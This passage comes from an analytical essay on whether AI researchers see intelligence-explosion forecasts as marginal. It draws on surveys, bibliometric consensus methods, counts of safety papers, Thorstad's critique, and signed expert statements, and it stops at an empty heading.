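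Closeness to the technology may explain part of the divide. One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from those years proved false. Later events partly support this. Todd found that AI experts had expected too little progress up to October 2026, and company leaders only slightly too much. If closeness explained the whole divide, the four people who had left leading companies should have agreed with those who stayed, but their views on the path ahead were mixed. Four people are too few to settle the question, and they may have left because they had doubts.

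Selection could produce the same divide without anyone changing their mind, because researchers who are already convinced move from universities to the companies. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of closeness, someone would have to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs.

The interviews don't fit well with the sceptics' simplest charge, that companies exaggerate to please investors. Company staff spoke anonymously, and the participants who expressed little concern were largely academics, so the company researchers were mostly describing a danger in their own work. It is harder to rule out that their employment biased them, because people can come to believe sincerely in whatever their employer's value depends on.

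The academic habit of criticism has some justification after decades of broken promises about AI. Unfamiliarity with AI safety may also contribute to researchers' lack of worry, although Field's earlier survey could not show whether it is a cause or a result.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. When reading a poll, company researchers' opinion deserves extra weight if they are confident because of what they have seen, but much less if the companies mainly hire people who were already confident.

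### Reports from China and Europe

A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, dismiss an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies mostly want to build applications and make money. Participants with experience of Germany and Britain also described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

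This is a few people's impression of what others think, and Field and colleagues call it speculative. Survey data support the European half better than the Chinese half. Michael and colleagues found that 61% of their American respondents but only 31% of the Europeans thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful way. Respondents who thought so were also more likely to see recent models as steps toward AGI. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI eleven years earlier than others did. Both accounts could be right, because Asia includes more than China and people can expect human-level AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

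### The professional cost of raising the subject

The only direct evidence that these views can hurt a researcher's career is two remarks from these interviews, one about being taken for a crackpot and one about losing funding. The PhD student who made the first added that people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. The second came from a researcher at a company, so it is second-hand, and neither remark mentions anybody who lost a grant or a job. Researchers at companies may face ridicule too, since one of them defended the word "singularity" while acknowledging that people mock it.

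These remarks date from the summer of 2025, and the subject has since become easier to raise in technical papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a literature review from July, opens with Good's argument. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), from September, cites both Good and Yudkowsky and calls the prospect an active subject of debate. The July review also separates limited forms of self-improvement, such as a model revising its own answers, from the open-ended kind. An author can now study the limited forms and cite Good without making a forecast. Any remaining stigma may attach more to forecasting a singularity than to writing about self-improvement.

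### How a view can seem rarer than it is

When people hide an opinion, their colleagues underestimate how common it is. Let *p* be the share of a group who hold a view, *s* the share of those people who speak up, and *t* the share of everyone else who speak up against it. A newcomer who judges only by what people say will conclude that the view's support is

apparent share = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*)

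Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers in a university department privately expect an intelligence explosion. If a quarter of them say so and half of the 60 sceptics voice their doubts, a newcomer hears from 10 believers and 30 sceptics, and concludes that 25% of the department expects an explosion. Now suppose that a company has the same split of opinion, but three quarters of the believers speak up and only a quarter of the sceptics do. A newcomer there hears from 30 believers and 15 sceptics, and concludes that 67% expect an explosion. The divide that participants described could therefore come partly from differences in what people say at work, and what they believe may differ less than it appears.

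The error can sustain itself, because people who think they are in a small minority have more reason to keep quiet. Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because she expects reviewers to reject it.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reproduces it with AI agents in a simulated group. The prompts made 80% of the agents privately oppose a policy. After a discussion in which most agents conformed, opponents running on three different models estimated the share of opponents at 66%, 49% and 42% on average. Simulated agents are not evidence about AI researchers, but comparing the estimated share with the true one works just as well for people.

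Some people already suspect this kind of gap among AI researchers. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers discuss AGI far too calmly in public, given that half the respondents to a survey of the field put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% or more. A commenter objected that this reads too much into the survey answers. If the commenter is right, the researchers may not be hiding anything, because their answers never reflected beliefs they would act on.

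### Guessed and actual opinion in 2022

Michael and colleagues measured the gap directly. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements and then guessed, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each. Subtracting actual support from the average guess measures perceived marginality, and a negative number means respondents thought a view was rarer than it is.

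| Statement, in short | Actually agreed | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 |
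| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |

If many researchers had been hiding their agreement with the singularity writers, the first four differences should have been clearly negative. Only one was, and differences like it were common in this survey. People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, so they usually underestimate support for majority views. Respondents did this even with opinions that carry no stigma. They guessed 14 points too low on whether the field focuses too much on scale (72% agreed) and 15 points too low on whether ethics can conflict with scientific progress (74%).

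The same tendency makes the accurate guesses about AGI less impressive. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows AGI is controversial, but people with no idea would also have guessed about 50% and come close. The guess about catastrophe is better evidence, because 37% is some distance from 50%. Individuals were much less accurate than the averages suggest. Michael and colleagues found that people who were only "slightly confident" in their guesses did best but still missed by 18.5 points on average, and the "completely confident" did worst, missing by 20.9.

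The largest gap in the survey was in the opposite direction. Respondents thought almost half of their colleagues believed scaling could solve practically anything, but only 17% did. Enthusiasts for scaling were evidently prominent enough to seem far more numerous than they were. Some respondents may also have expected more company researchers in the sample, but 73% of respondents were academics.

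The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers the team wanted to reach. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the field's main professional society, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. The catastrophe question drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something milder than nuclear war, so the 36% who agreed probably don't include everyone with serious worries. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose the data and the design. The word "plausible" is also vague, and 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that their field's future impact would be good. The answers predate ChatGPT by about five months, so they describe opinion in 2022 rather than today.

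Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise since. The nearest later evidence comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who asked 671 researchers in October 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", compared with 59% in 2022. In the full 2023 sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If that share held among the 671, at least one in eight thought other people's concerns came largely from misunderstanding but gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance themselves. They may have had the general public in mind, as Grace and colleagues suggest, because the question did not specify whose concerns it meant. Grace and colleagues did not ask them to guess how many of their colleagues were worried, and nobody seems to have asked AI researchers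 to guess how many of their colleagues expect an intelligence explosion.

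## Publication and citation records

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, authors and citations and tracing the links between them. Unlike surveys and interviews, it doesn't depend on who agrees to answer, and publication records go back further than any poll. Climate researchers have used it to measure agreement in their field since 2004. Their methods work less well for forecasts about AI, but they are the best place to start in finding out how marginal the singularity writers' claims are.

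### Agreement among climate papers

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". She found none that disagreed with the consensus that people are causing global warming, and she counted 75% as endorsing it. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and 1,189 did so for 2,142 papers.

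About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, so the result depends heavily on the denominator.

| Papers counted | Number | Share endorsing human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| All abstracts | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Abstracts that took a position | 4,014 | 97.1% |
| All papers that their authors rated | 2,142 | 62.7% |
| Author-rated papers that took a position | 1,381 | 97.2% |

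The well-known 97% figure for the climate consensus excludes the majority of papers, whose abstracts took no position. Cook and colleagues defend this on the ground that scientists seldom restate what nobody in their field disputes. Scientists' ratings of their own papers support that defense, since they rated 53.8% of the papers with no position in the abstract as endorsing the consensus. But the abstract ratings also missed some dissent. Among the 2,142 papers rated both ways, volunteers reading the abstracts found 12 that rejected the consensus, while the scientists who wrote the papers reported 39.

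The rule for what counts as a position matters as much as the denominator. When Cook's team applied its stricter rule to nearly the same papers that Oreskes had read, the share counted as endorsing human-caused warming fell from 75% to 28%. Oreskes had assumed that a paper about the effects of warming, or about ways to limit it, accepts the usual account of its cause. Among the 71 of these papers that had author ratings, the share was 69%, so her assumption was roughly correct in that field.

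Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert credibility in climate change*, counted people instead of papers. They used signed public statements to sort 1,372 researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced that people are warming the climate, then compared the two groups' publication records. Only three researchers fell into both groups, the team explained on the blog RealClimate, two of them because they had signed a statement they did not support. The Journalist's Resource adds that 908 of the 1,372 had published at least 20 climate papers. According to Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, 97–98% of the most active publishers were convinced, and the unconvinced had much weaker publication records.

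The nearest equivalent for AI, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, doesn't show the gap in prominence found between the two sides in climate science. Highly cited authors were about as likely as other respondents to give an outcome as bad as human extinction at least a 5% chance. Nobody has published the same comparison for belief in an intelligence explosion.

### Agreement in the shape of a citation network

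Rating abstracts requires someone to judge what each author thinks. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a measure that doesn't require such judgements. They reasoned that papers mostly cite others in their own camp while scientists disagree, but that once the question is settled, everyone cites a common core and the camps become harder to distinguish in the citation network.

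Their measure of division is modularity. The physicist Mark Newman defines it in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006) as the number of links inside groups minus the number expected if the same links fell at random. Expressed as a share of all links, it is

*Q* = Σ (*e* − *a*²)

where the sum runs over the groups, *e* is the share of links with both ends in a group, and *a* is the share of all link ends that belong to it. Suppose that a network has 100 links and two camps, each with half of the link ends. Chance alone would put a quarter of the links inside each camp (½ × ½), or 50 in total. If 90 links fall inside the camps, *Q* is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If 55 do, *Q* is only 0.05.

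In *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, Newman and Michelle Girvan give 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range of modularity for networks with strong divisions. They also warn that their algorithms always find some division, even in a random network. Camps found this way are therefore not evidence of a real split until they have been compared with what chance would produce.

The clearest worked case is by adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. The United States Supreme Court had been hearing conflicting claims about whether researchers agreed on how the children of same-sex couples fare. To find out, adams and Light did the following:

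1. They searched a database for publications on the subject, which gave them 19,430, and recorded which ones cited which.
2. They divided the record into overlapping periods, each about as long as the typical age of a citation at the time.
3. For each period, they ran an algorithm that looks for camps and calculated the modularity.
4. They adjusted the result for the number of papers, because modularity changes with the size of a network.
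5. They looked for a fall followed by a long stretch at a low level, which is the sign of consensus.

Modularity fell from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Because the search had also picked up irrelevant work, including studies of same-sex twins, adams and Light repeated the analysis on three smaller sets of papers, found by following citations from expert statements. The pattern was the same, though agreement seemed to arrive later in the smaller sets. A citation network can show that researchers have stopped dividing into camps, but not what they concluded, so adams and Light also had to read the most cited tenth of papers from selected periods. They found that the field had agreed that the children do no worse.

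Shwed and Bearman tested their method on settled questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and on two that were contested at the time. The project summary on Grantome lists those two as whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism. In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), three other sociologists objected that the method treats citations as approval and missing citations as disagreement. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood the role of the camps. They added that sorting citations into positive and negative would require expert judgement, which the method was meant to avoid.

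For singularity forecasts, the critics have the stronger argument, because a researcher who cites Kurzweil may well be attacking him. In the same-sex parenting literature, adams and Light note that several authors cited a 2012 paper that claimed harm to children solely to refute it, which made the paper look more important than it was.

Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that modularity rose over two decades but dropped sharply when the journals began labeling each article by discipline. Modularity also depends on both the number of camps and how far apart they are, so the same change in the score can have different causes.

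### Why forecasts are harder to measure

A forecast for 2045 can't be decisively tested before 2045, whereas climate scientists can keep testing whether people cause warming, and the results gradually settle the question. Researchers can measure parts of the argument for a forecast, such as the returns to research effort, but they could agree on those and still disagree about the date. It also matters when someone wrote about a forecast, because scepticism about human-level AI by 2030 was a different opinion in 1993 than it is in 2026.

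Silence is also harder to interpret in machine-learning abstracts than in climate abstracts. An author who studies shrinking glaciers has to assume something about why the air is warming, but an author who speeds up image recognition doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence. Suppose that, of 10,000 machine-learning abstracts, 30 predict an intelligence explosion, 10 reject the idea and the rest don't mention it. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are probably similar. A defender of the forecasts could say that 75% of papers with a position predict an explosion, and a critic could say that 0.3% of all papers do. Neither figure is much evidence of what the other 9,960 authors think.

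Oreskes could treat a paper on limiting warming as agreement about what caused the warming, but a paper on controlling superhuman AI does not show that its author agrees with the singularity writers. The author may think such systems are improbable but still worth preparing for.

Another weakness of the network method is that it detects a dispute only if both sides write papers about it. If believers in an intelligence explosion write about it and cite one another while doubters work on other things, the network will contain one tight group and no rival group. By Shwed and Bearman's criterion, this would count as consensus, even though most of the field had ignored the subject.

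Much of the debate takes place in venues that citation databases cover poorly. Kurzweil and Bostrom reached most of their readers through books, and Kokotajlo and colleagues published on a website. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of AI safety research, leaves out the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, though it describes them as central to discussion in some communities. A low count in a database shows that the forecasts have had little place in academic publishing, but it doesn't measure how much people have written about them or how good that writing is.

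### What the existing counts cover

Several teams have counted research on related subjects. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the singularity debate. In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. Many were false hits, such as papers about the existential risk an illness poses to a patient.

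The team then grouped the documents by how much their reference lists overlapped. Discarding irrelevant groups left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the most common subject, followed closely by climate change. Most documents in the AI cluster examine the dangers, but it also includes papers arguing that the risk is overstated, near-term studies, and work on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. A document can therefore be in the AI cluster without endorsing a forecast.

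The most quoted figure for safety's share of AI research is 2%, which Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from a 2024 analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. That analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, called safety a drop in the bucket. ETO's update a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, finds about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The number of articles grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew, and safety's share was still about 2%. The newest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, imply roughly 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024 but don't include a share.

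If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, the field produced about 2.25 million articles in six years, or 375,000 a year. The 150 documents a year on catastrophic and existential risks of every kind equal about 0.04% of that. The two databases differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life. They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched for only two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI". The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning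 conferences since 2019.

| Count | How the team found the papers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | Two phrases about catastrophic and existential risk | to July 2024 | 3,437 found, 1,105 kept |
| ETO | Trained classifier with a broad definition of safety | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Combinations of AI, safety and system-life terms | to November 2023 | 2,783 found, 383 kept |
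| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model reading titles and abstracts | 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794 |

Four of the five teams say they measured AI safety, and their counts range from 383 to about 45,000. None of the five searched for "singularity" or "intelligence explosion".

### Why "AI safety" is a poor stand-in

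ETO's 2% covers work that fits the definition in its *How we define AI safety tools*, which is work on making AI systems do their jobs with few harmful side effects. That includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias and coping with noisy data. None of this requires any view about superintelligence, so the 2% shouldn't be used as the share of researchers who take the singularity writers seriously. In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data.

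The definition also leaves out most of what singularity writers do. ETO excludes research agendas, polls of researchers, and work on indirect effects, such as whether widespread AI might destabilise governments. A paper that forecast an intelligence explosion without proposing a way to make systems safer would probably not qualify, and neither would the AI Impacts surveys. Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts wouldn't count as safety research under any of these definitions. The 2% therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on interest in the singularity.

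The conference count is more useful because it divides safety papers by subject. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with an especially large jump between 2023 and 2024, just after ETO's data on shares end. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and eight are on strategy and forecasting. Those eight make up about one in 7,000 of all papers accepted at the three conferences, and even they may not concern an intelligence explosion. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it would also have missed papers that discuss an intelligence explosion only in the main text.

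Publication counts like this one reveal little about what researchers believe. AI Impacts recruited respondents for its 2023 survey from conferences such as these, and 29% of them thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be correct. Yet almost none of their conference papers are about forecasting. The simplest explanation is that the conferences reward new methods and experiments, and researchers who expect an explosion in ten years still need to publish in the meantime. Fear of ridicule may also contribute, but the counts can't separate the two causes.

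The growth in safety papers nonetheless shows that some of the singularity writers' concerns have gained standing. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder dedicated to the subject. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, so most of the new work comes from outside that circle. These counts don't show whether the new authors share the older circle's worries. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, a similar count of companies' publications from January 2026, warns that the connection between such numbers and what one really wants to know is doubtful.

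### The distance between safety and ethics researchers

Critics of the singularity writers often come from AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They often object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. If safety and ethics researchers never work together, each group could easily regard the other's concerns as marginal.

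*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. It maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

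Modularity measures how far this is from chance. The three percentages are consistent with about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the camps. Safety then has 55% of the link ends and ethics 45%, so random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of collaborations inside a camp. The modularity is therefore about 0.83 − 0.51 = 0.32, at the lower end of Newman and Girvan's range for strong divisions. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels and rewired the network 1,000 times, and almost never found this much separation by chance.

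The divide is real, but 83% probably exaggerates it. The three percentages agree only if the calculation excludes authors whose work matched both safety and ethics keywords, and they made up 51% of the network. A single paper using terms from both lists put someone in this middle group, so many of them may not meaningfully bridge the two camps. Even so, the network is hard to describe as two sealed communities when half its members belong to neither.

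Co-authorship records also don't show why the two communities keep apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises earlier work that identified four kinds of relationship between them: open confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and critical attempts at bridging. The first three would produce few joint papers, but only confrontation would mean that ethics researchers had considered the singularity writers' claims and rejected them.

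Researchers disagree even about the origins of the safety camp. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which would make its growth a success for singularity writers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see it as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation and medicine, and worry that tying it to existential risk drives away researchers who doubt such forecasts. Both accounts fit part of the evidence, but the counts in the previous section suggest that the engineering part of the camp is much larger.

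### Philosophy as a test case

The reception of the singularity hypothesis is easier to follow in philosophy, a smaller field whose journals publish arguments about whether a claim is true. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, David Chalmers remarked that academics had largely neglected the subject, and he set out to treat it carefully. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lists what followed: a special journal issue, several volumes of essays and Bostrom's book. Thorstad's paper, a rebuttal of the hypothesis, appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal.

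Judged by attention and place of publication, the singularity hypothesis is less marginal in philosophy than it was in 2010. These measures don't show how many philosophers agree with it. Thorstad acknowledges that the hypothesis has prominent defenders and the support of "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers, but he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

He argues against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which self-improving AI grows in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth would usually be too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

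Thorstad points out that growth like this has misled forecasters before. A well-known 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain why growth would keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, and he gives five reasons for doubt:

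- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- Progress depends on many components, and the slowest can hold back the rest.
- Physics and cost set limits, as they do when engineers try to fit more transistors on a chip.
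- Better hardware brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. Transistor counts on leading chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to overcome these doubts. According to Riley Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chalmers relies on the premise that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than average but helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed almost nothing. Thorstad answers that this shows the premise holding at one point, but an intelligence explosion requires it to keep holding as intelligence increases. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably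 cleverer than he was and did not design a computer, so Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design.

Thorstad disputes Bostrom's premise that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months on roughly constant human effort, from which Bostrom argued that a growing AI workforce would make it double faster and faster. The effort had grown enormously. Thorstad cites an estimate by economists that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

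This is a good correction, but it weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. The test is whether Forethought's *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. If productivity fell eighteenfold while progress held steady, effort rose about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings. Chip capacity, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times over the same period, so *r* for chips was around 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a feedback loop if the chips themselves could have done the research.

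Thorstad can still use his fifth reason, that more hardware doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. That is a serious obstacle to one machine becoming vastly smarter than any person, but it matters less for Forethought's version of the loop, in which more hardware runs more copies of a human-level researcher. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about which claim to call the singularity. Thorstad's bottlenecks apply to both versions and remain the better reason for doubt.

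Replies to the paper in the comments under Harris's summary make similar arguments. One commenter wrote that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most work and people can keep making more AI. Another answered that diminishing returns were meant only as a reason to ask for a strong argument, not as a decisive obstacle, and that the paper was about intelligence, not the economy. This commenter added that economists generally regard an economic singularity as a fringe view, though many will discuss it. A third thought the demand for evidence was unfair because it was unclear what would satisfy Thorstad short of an actual explosion.

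The discussion also shows why the two sides leave different publication records. The paper's defender advised its critics to publish in leading economics journals and present their work to economics departments. One critic replied that economists would probably dismiss the premise as crazy, and that persuading them wasn't a good use of time. If many people who expect an explosion feel the same way, journals will contain more criticism than support, regardless of how many people hold each view.

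### A study that would measure the forecasts directly

To test whether singularity forecasts are marginal among researchers, a team could count papers on the forecasts themselves, since a count of AI safety papers can't show this. The count would have five steps, and two people could do the rating in a few months.

The team starts with seed works that are the main statements of the forecasts: Good's paper, Vinge's essay, Kurzweil's book, Yudkowsky's report on the economics of an intelligence explosion, *Superintelligence* and *AI 2027*. It adds an academic defence by Chalmers and an academic attack by Thorstad. For each work, it merges citations to different editions, preprints and web versions, which databases often record separately.

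The team collects everything that cites a seed work, along with the results of a full-text search such as ("intelligence explosion" OR "technological singularity" OR "recursive self-improvement" OR "superintelligence") AND ("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning"). Searching for "singularity" alone would also return papers about black holes and about the positions in which a robot arm jams. To see what the search misses, the team first compiles a list of 100 relevant papers by hand and checks how many of them the search finds. It keeps journals, conferences, preprints and forum posts separate so that readers can see how the results differ by venue. Citations in policy documents bear on influence, which is a separate question.

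Two raters code each paper's stance from the passages around each mention or citation, with names and venues hidden. They record separately whether the paper accepts, rejects or takes no position on the claims about possibility, likelihood, date and priority. Ideally one rater is sympathetic to the forecasts and the other sceptical, to avoid the problem that Cook's volunteers all shared the view they were measuring. Even those volunteers disagreed at first on 33% of endorsement ratings, and a third person had to settle 16% of all ratings.

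Raw agreement can be misleading when most mentions are neutral. If each rater marks 90% of passages as "no position", they will agree on 82% by luck alone (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agree on 91% of such passages get a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, which is only moderate. The team also asks a sample of authors to code their own papers as a check.

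Citation counts should be adjusted for field and age, because a philosophy paper with 30 citations may be famous while a machine-learning paper with as many may be ordinary. The usual method is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. If the averages were 6 for philosophy and 40 for machine learning, these two papers would score 5 and 0.75. ETO reports an average of 28 citations for AI safety articles and 16 for AI articles overall, but that comparison doesn't adjust for age or subfield.

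The last step is to check whether machine-learning researchers cite the forecasts less than expected, given how often they cite similar works. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019), a model for this step, compared 224 climate contrarians with 224 climate scientists. It used about 50,000 other climate researchers as a comparison group when tracing who cited whom. The scientists had 17 times the contrarians' citation authority.

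For the AI study, the team matches each seed work with others of the same type, year and total citations that also discuss the future or the social effects of AI. It then works out what share of the matched works' citations come from machine-learning venues. The number expected for the seed works is

expected = Σ (citations from all fields × machine-learning share for matched works)

The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

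| Type of seed work | Citations from all fields | Machine-learning share for matched works | Expected | Observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,400 | 8% | 112 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Journal and conference papers | 400 | 16% | 64 | 38 | 0.59 |
| Preprints and websites | 200 | 12% | 24 | 12 | 0.50 |
| All | 2,000 | | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |

In this invented case, machine-learning researchers cite the forecasts 40% as often as they cite comparable works. If the team had applied the 16% share for papers to everything instead of matching works by type, it would have expected 320 citations and got a ratio of 0.25, mostly because machine-learning researchers rarely cite books of any kind.

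To check whether 0.40 could be due to chance, the team draws 1,000 random sets of matched works and counts each set's machine-learning citations. If only 12 sets have 80 or fewer, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Ordinary formulas would understate the role of chance, because one author can supply a dozen citations.

Suppose the stance codes show that 18 of the 80 citing papers accept that an explosion is likely, 12 reject it and 50 mention it in passing. Acceptance is then 60% among papers that take a position and 23% among all citing papers, and the team should publish both figures. It should also split the results by date. If the ratio of actual to expected citations rose from 0.2 (12 to 60) before 2020 to about 0.5 (68 to 140) afterwards, while the balance of acceptance and rejection stayed the same, the forecasts would have gained attention among machine-learning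 researchers but not agreement.

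## Joint statements, expert panels and official assessments

Unlike surveys, which count anonymous answers, joint statements and panel reports name the people involved. In 2009 a panel of well-known AI researchers was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were among 22 authors who urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, set up the 2009 panel and co-wrote the 2026 paper. The two texts make different claims, so they conflict less than they appear to.

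### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

While president of the AAAI, Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel met in California in February 2009. In an interim report that August, the two chairs recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was equally sceptical of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

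The panel's members agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely the different versions were. The panel doubted that an explosion was likely, but it left open whether one was possible and supported modest research on the topic. The chairs published no vote, so "overall" could mean nearly everyone or a bare majority.

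### Signed statements from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is only about priority. It does not mention superintelligence, self-improvement or a date, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it.

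The company heads were less willing to sign a call for binding rules. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, points to the demand for binding regulation, which AI companies seldom support. The 2023 sentence contained no specific demands of them. A missing signature may therefore reflect an objection to binding rules and be weak evidence of how the person sees the danger.

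A month later the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement on superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did many people from outside science. The preamble mentions the coming decade only as the period in which AI companies hope to build it. People could sign if they thought superintelligence was realistic enough to be worth banning, even if they did not expect it soon or through an intelligence explosion.

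### The paper of September 2026

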